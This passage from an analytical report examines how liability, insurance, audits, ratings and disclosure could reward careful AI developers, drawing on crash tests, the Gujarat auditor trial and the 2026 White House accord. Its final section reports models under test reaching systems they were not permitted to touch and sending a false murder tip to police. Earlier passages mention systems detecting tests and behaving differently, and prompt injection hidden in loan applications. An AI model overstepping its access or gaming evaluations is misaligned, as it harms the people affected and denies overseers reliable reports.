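Evidence from older industries suggests that liability and insurance can reduce accidents when premiums depend on risk. US employers pay for workplace injuries through workers' compensation, a form of strict liability, and among larger employers, those with more accidents pay higher premiums. Moore and Viscusi estimated in *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990) that deaths at work would have been as much as a third higher without workers' compensation.

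Underground fuel tanks offer a more direct comparison. Some US states ran funds that paid for cleaning up leaks and charged all tank owners about the same. When one state closed its fund, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for old or badly maintained tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that leaks became more than 20% less frequent after this change. AI models are harder to assess, because insurers have no indicator as simple as a tank's age to predict how a model will behave in a recession.

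Moral hazard occurs in motor insurance. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) studied US states that adopted "no-fault" laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents they cause. It estimated that these laws increased road deaths by around 6%, and that wider insurance cover also increased them.

Making the manufacturer liable can also make users less careful. A 1994 US law ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft once the aircraft were 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that aircraft became less likely to have an accident after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. A bank might test a lending model less thoroughly if the provider had to pay for every mistake. Courts can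 reduce this danger by dividing the blame, as the jury did between Tesla and the driver.

The effect of liability on innovation depends on how large the liability is and who bears it. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, as manufacturers redesigned their products to be safer, while very high costs were associated with less. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that when US states limited the damages patients could win from doctors, patents on medical devices fell by about 14%, apparently because doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits had less reason to buy safer equipment.

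The same two economists, Galasso and Luo, found the opposite effect among suppliers of materials. In the early 1990s, makers of plastics used in medical implants faced a wave of lawsuits over implants that other companies had designed. Several stopped selling to implant makers because the sales were tiny compared with the legal risk. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) shows that new implant patents then fell sharply, while the suppliers' own innovation hardly changed. Congress protected the suppliers from most such claims in 1998. A general-purpose AI provider is in a similar position when a hospital or bank pays it a small fee and uses its model for decisions that could lead to very large claims.

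## Can audits, ratings and disclosure reward careful developers?

A developer gains little from being careful if customers, investors and regulators can't tell it apart from a careless rival. Audits, ratings and published records could show them the difference before an accident happens. At least one rating has led AI developers to disclose more, but there is no good evidence that any rating has changed a developer's sales or made its models more robust. Outsiders can check few of the developers' claims, and developers usually choose and pay their own auditors.

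### What outsiders need to check a claim

If a provider tells a bank "our model is robust", the bank has nothing to test. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), by researchers from about 30 organisations, calls a claim verifiable if it could turn out to be false and evidence and arguments can show how likely it is to be true. To make its claim verifiable, the provider could say, "Outside testers hid instructions in 1,000 loan applications, and the version now on sale followed none of them." To check this, the bank would need access to the model, a similar set of applications, an agreed definition of following an instruction, and proof that the testers used the version it is buying.

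Even a true claim of this kind has limits. If a model fails each test with probability *p*, its chance of passing all *n* tests is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

This probability drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bank can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but after 100 tests it can only rule out rates above 3%. If 5,000 applicants a year hid instructions, 15 of them would still succeed at a failure rate of 0.3%. The calculation also assumes that real attacks resemble the tests, and attackers who know what the testers tried will try something else.

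Claims about explainability and accountability need different evidence. An outsider checking whether a model's stated reasons are faithful has to change inputs such as an applicant's income or postcode and see whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. Checking whether a provider fixes serious faults within 30 days requires records that the provider can't secretly edit.

Brundage and colleagues proposed ten mechanisms that would make more claims checkable. Developers and governments have since adopted most of them at least in part:

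| Type | Mechanism | Adoption by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Outside audits | Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month |
| Institutional | Red-teaming | Common among leading developers |
| Institutional | Payments to outsiders who find bias or safety faults | Several developers offer them |
| Institutional | Sharing records of incidents | A public database since 2020; some legal duties to report |
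| Software | Audit trails | EU law will require logs for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| Software | Interpretability | A large research field, but rarely good enough to prove a claim |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | In some consumer products, such as phone keyboards |
| Hardware | Secure chips | Available in leading AI chips |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | Mostly developers' own estimates |
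| Hardware | Computing power for academics | A US government pilot since 2024 |

Secure chips could show a bank whether it is using the model that an auditor tested. Such a chip can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the model it is running and sign it with a key that the provider can't copy. The bank could then compare this fingerprint with the one the auditor recorded. Companies mostly use these chips to keep data confidential, so in practice a bank has to trust what the provider says about which model it is running.

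### Why silence should look suspicious

Economists argue that companies might disclose their products' quality even if no law requires it. For example, three providers sell models worth £120,000, £80,000 and £40,000 to a bank. The bank can't tell the models apart, so it offers each provider the average of £80,000. The best provider publishes proof of its quality and gets £120,000. The bank now knows that the other two models are worth £60,000 on average, so the second provider also publishes and gets £80,000. Only the worst provider stays silent, and the bank correctly offers it £40,000.

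This chain breaks if proof is expensive. If an audit costs £30,000, it is worth buying for the best provider, which gains £40,000 from it, but not for the second-best, which gains only £20,000. The chain also breaks if buyers don't realise that silence suggests a bad result. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which players with bad results often kept them secret, and the players who had to guess the results guessed too high. The chain doesn't start at all if any provider can make the same claim without proof.

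### Nine companies and no grade above C+

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies in July. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The table shows the overall results, the results for current harms and existential safety, and which companies answered the institute's survey.

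| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | No |
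| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The "current harms" domain is the closest to robustness, because it includes safety benchmarks and how well a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. On that measure Meta, fourth overall, did worse than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The index counts interpretability research, but none of its 37 indicators covers whether a model can give a faithful reason for a decision, so a bank that needs to explain refusals would learn almost nothing from the grades.

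The reviewers worked mainly from public documents, such as the reports companies publish with new models, plus news coverage and the survey. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also can't easily distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that does a lot but discloses little.

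The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them, but answering also helps a company's rating directly, because it gives reviewers more evidence and is itself one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call, organised by the institute itself, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably disagree with that call and still build robust models.

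Small differences between grades mean little. The institute's scale implies that OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. Reviewers could weigh the indicators in a domain as they liked, and not every reviewer graded every domain. If three people graded a domain and one of them changed a C to an F, the company's overall score would fall by 0.11. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. It also describes the results inconsistently. It says no company exceeds a C− for existential safety, but the best grade in its scorecard is a D+.

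The overall score is the average of six domain scores, including one for information sharing, so a company can raise it by publishing more. If xAI raised its information-sharing grade from a D to a B+, the best grade any company received in that domain, its overall grade would rise from an F to around a D with no change to its models.

### Promises to pause

The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks generally. But Anthropic kept its C+ from the previous winter despite breaking with its earlier promise.

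A promise that depends on rivals isn't necessarily worse. In the race models of Fudenberg and Koh, described earlier, a firm will stop if it can see that its rival has stopped too, whereas a firm that promises to stop alone may have good reason to break its word. But nobody could tell whether a company had kept the new promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the US and China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Neither has said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

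### The rise and fall of transparency scores

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford and other universities tried to avoid such judgements in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, first published in October 2023. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure. For example, a company might get a point for saying where its training data came from or how many people use its model.

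| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened after release. The average fell partly because the companies were different and the questions were harder. But a change in the list of companies can't explain why Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

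Wan and colleagues noticed that the largest developers ranked in the middle. They suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see no reward for a high one. If so, a ranking mostly helps keep companies from falling far behind their peers, and it is less effective even at that when they all become more secretive together.

Buyers also can't use a transparency score to tell which model is safer. A provider gets the same point for publishing a terrible test result as for publishing an excellent one. This is deliberate, since it reduces the penalty for honesty, but someone still has to read the results and act on them.

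### Has a rating changed what companies do?

The best evidence comes from the 2024 transparency index. The researchers asked developers to report on themselves, and on average each developer disclosed new information relevant to about 17 of the 100 questions. The rating therefore changed what companies published, at least for a while, but this doesn't show that they changed their models. The later fall in scores suggests that the effect on disclosure was fragile.

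The safety index is weaker evidence. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But several companies published more detailed frameworks around the same time, as deadlines under US and EU laws approached, and Meta would probably have published its own without the index.

Anthropic has the highest safety grade and its sales are growing, but the growth may come from better models, as an earlier section explained. Companies don't list safety grades among their buying criteria. A grade for a whole company is also little help to a bank that wants to know how one model handles loan applications.

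### Crash tests as a comparison

Car buyers once had as little information about safety as AI buyers have now. The US government started publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, began rating cars in a tougher frontal test in 1995. The institute generally buys its cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't send it a specially strengthened one. It has found that drivers of cars rated highest in that test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated lowest.

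Some of that difference may come from who buys which cars, but manufacturers clearly respond to the tests. They don't always respond as intended. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and carmakers strengthened that corner. When the institute repeated the crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with top ratings, only one did well. The institute then began rating the passenger's side too.

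A poor rating can hurt sales. In 1997 Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, gave the Rover 100 one star out of four. Demand collapsed, and Rover stopped making the car that year. The design was already 17 years old, however, so production would have ended soon anyway.

Carmakers were quicker to protect occupants than pedestrians, who don't choose the car. Euro NCAP rated pedestrian protection separately until 2009, when it included this in the overall score because progress had been so slow. A rating of lending models could go wrong in the same way if it measured bad loans, which cost the bank money, but not wrongful refusals.

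AI is harder to rate than cars because a provider can change a model the week after a test, and the same model behaves differently in a bank and a hospital. A system might also detect a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The method for fooling LIME and SHAP, described in the section on explanations, works the same way.

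### When the audited company pays the auditor

Auditors can examine parts of a company that public raters can't see, but the company usually pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues recognized this problem and recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund AI audits.

Let *V* be the profit an auditor expects from a client's future business, and *q* the extra chance of losing the client if it reports a failure. Let *d* be the chance that someone exposes a false pass, and *R* what that would cost the auditor. An auditor that cares only about money reports the failure when

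*dR* > *qV*

Suppose an auditor expects $1 million from a developer over five years and thinks that reporting bad news would raise its chance of dismissal by 60 percentage points. Honesty has an expected cost of $600,000. If a false pass has a 3% chance of exposure and exposure would cost the auditor $10 million in lost reputation, dishonesty has an expected cost of only $300,000, so the auditor passes the model. Re-checking enough audits to raise the chance of exposure to 10% would increase the expected cost of dishonesty to $1 million. If the developer couldn't choose or dismiss its auditor, *q* would be zero and the auditor would have nothing to gain from a false pass.

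Honest auditors don't fully solve the problem if the client can keep their reports secret. If five honest auditors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a given fault, a developer that hires all five privately has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report, which it can publish. Something similar happened in New York City, where employers paid for audits of their hiring tools and then decided not to publish them.

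### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether changing who pays makes auditors more honest. Under a scheme that began in the 1990s, factories with high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and negotiated the fee.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They left 240 under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233:

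- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

The researchers also measured pollution themselves in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a major air pollutant, but 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit.

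Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new rules, so incompetence alone doesn't explain the old results. Factories with the reformed audits cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The trial shows that better auditing can improve the thing being audited, which almost no study of AI has shown. Because the researchers made their four changes together, they couldn't say how much each one contributed. Conditions were also more favourable than in AI. Pollution has a numerical limit and engineers can measure it with a probe, while few people agree on what a robust language model should score. The Gujarat regulator could also close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, so factories had reason to fear an honest report.

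### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. A company should set internal controls on its most advanced models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

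The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

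The auditor arrives a month before the standards are due. Each company writes its own standards, so a developer with modest ones can pass the audit more easily than a developer with ambitious ones.

The next table compares the accord with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who sees the findings | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US insurers' crash tests | The insurers' institute | Insurers | Everyone | A low public rating |
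| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | The regulator | Possible penalties or closure |
| Gujarat, trial rules | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The regulator | Possible penalties or closure |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | A committee of its board | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

Auditors under the accord are chosen and paid much as they were under Gujarat's old system, but there is no regulator to read their reports. The four layers don't include publishing the findings, so a careful developer can't count on an audit to win customers from a careless one. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI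 safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might agree to examine only a narrow part of a system, or might check controls it helped to design, and customers could mistake its report for a general endorsement. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, explain what they left out and submit their work to independent review. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it business. The objections are still sound, and the Gujarat trial supports the concern about conflicts of interest.

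An audit under the accord could still help. The internal team may find faults that nobody had looked for, and directors who receive a written warning can't later say they didn't know. Victims' lawyers could use that warning as evidence, which gives the board a reason to act on bad findings but also gives managers a reason to keep the auditor's questions narrow.

The accord mostly covers robustness in extreme cases, such as models that help with cyberattacks or break into other companies' systems, and accountability inside the company. It doesn't address whether a person affected by a decision can get an explanation or compensation.

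### An industry standards body

The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and three of them had already begun to plan a formal standards body. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September. It would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and be modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

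FINRA is a private organisation funded by fees from US stockbroking firms. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or expel them from the business. It has power that a club of AI companies would lack, because US law requires almost every stockbroking firm that deals with the public to belong, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

Such a body could fix the main weakness of the accord. It could collect fees from every developer, assign auditors itself and re-check some of their work, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. It could also publish results in a common format, so that careful developers get some credit. But if its largest members controlled its budget and appointments, they would together be the auditors' client, and might prefer standards that all of them could meet cheaply.

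The other difficulty is getting developers to join. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. If joining is voluntary, the developers with the most to hide can stay out, and members bear costs that their rivals avoid. Customers could correct this by requiring membership, but so far few have required anything similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also argues that design choices will decide whether a FINRA-style regulator works.

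A state might act first. Massachusetts senators have proposed that large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with other big technology companies over the proposal. Frequent checks suit products that change quickly, but they also make an evaluator more dependent on the developer for repeat business, unless someone else appoints the evaluator.

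### How companies kept earlier promises

AI companies had also made promises to a president before the September accord. In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The promises included outside testing, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and public reports on what systems can and can't do.

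In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores are a poor measure of security, because a company may protect its weights well and prefer not to describe how. But they do show that most of the companies promised to protect their weights without giving anyone a way to check.

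Promises are easier to judge when they are tied to a date or a specific product. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, xAI and Google were among the companies that promised to publish safety frameworks and be open about risks. xAI published a draft in February 2025, said it would finish within three months, and missed that deadline by about three months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model roughly three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise, while Google said it was meeting its commitments. Both companies published their documents after public criticism, which suggests that criticism can speed up disclosure when a document is obviously missing.

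California's SB 53 has since made large developers' published frameworks enforceable. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI may have violated the law when it released its latest models. According to the group, OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

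The group could make that complaint only because OpenAI had said in advance what it would publish. If a developer had a vaguer framework, the group would have found nothing to complain about. If the state ignores such complaints, developers will learn that precise promises carry little legal risk but also little weight. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California applies the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

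### The dispute over late incident reports

Companies have the least to gain from disclosing their own accidents. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that models under test had reached systems they were not supposed to touch. California's SB 53 requires companies to report serious incidents, but it did not cover the OpenAI hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

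On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described further cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. One was the false murder tip that the Philadelphia police received in July (see the previous section). The police had marked it as spam, so it did little damage, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. Anthropic said the overall impact was minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

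The police were complaining about two delays. Anthropic took a long time to notice what its model had done, then needed more time to investigate and tell them. A legal deadline for reporting usually covers only the second delay. California's 15 days, for instance, start when the developer discovers the incident. Since the 15 days would never start for a company that never reads its logs, a strict deadline by itself could discourage companies from looking.

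Public reaction can have the same effect. One developer might read all its logs, find 40 incidents and publish every one. A rival with 100 incidents might read a tenth of its logs, find 10 and publish 5. Anyone who compared the published totals would think the first developer was eight times as dangerous, even though it had fewer than half as many incidents.

A fairer comparison would also show what share of its logs each company had read and how long it took to find each incident. An outside auditor could check those figures by reading a random sample of the logs. A regulator could then penalise companies that fail to review their logs and be more lenient with those that report the incidents they find.

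Since the 1970s, US pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for it, unless the mistake led to an accident or a crime. Injured passengers can still sue. A similar rule for AI could waive the fine when a developer promptly reports a minor incident, while still letting anyone harmed by the model claim compensation.
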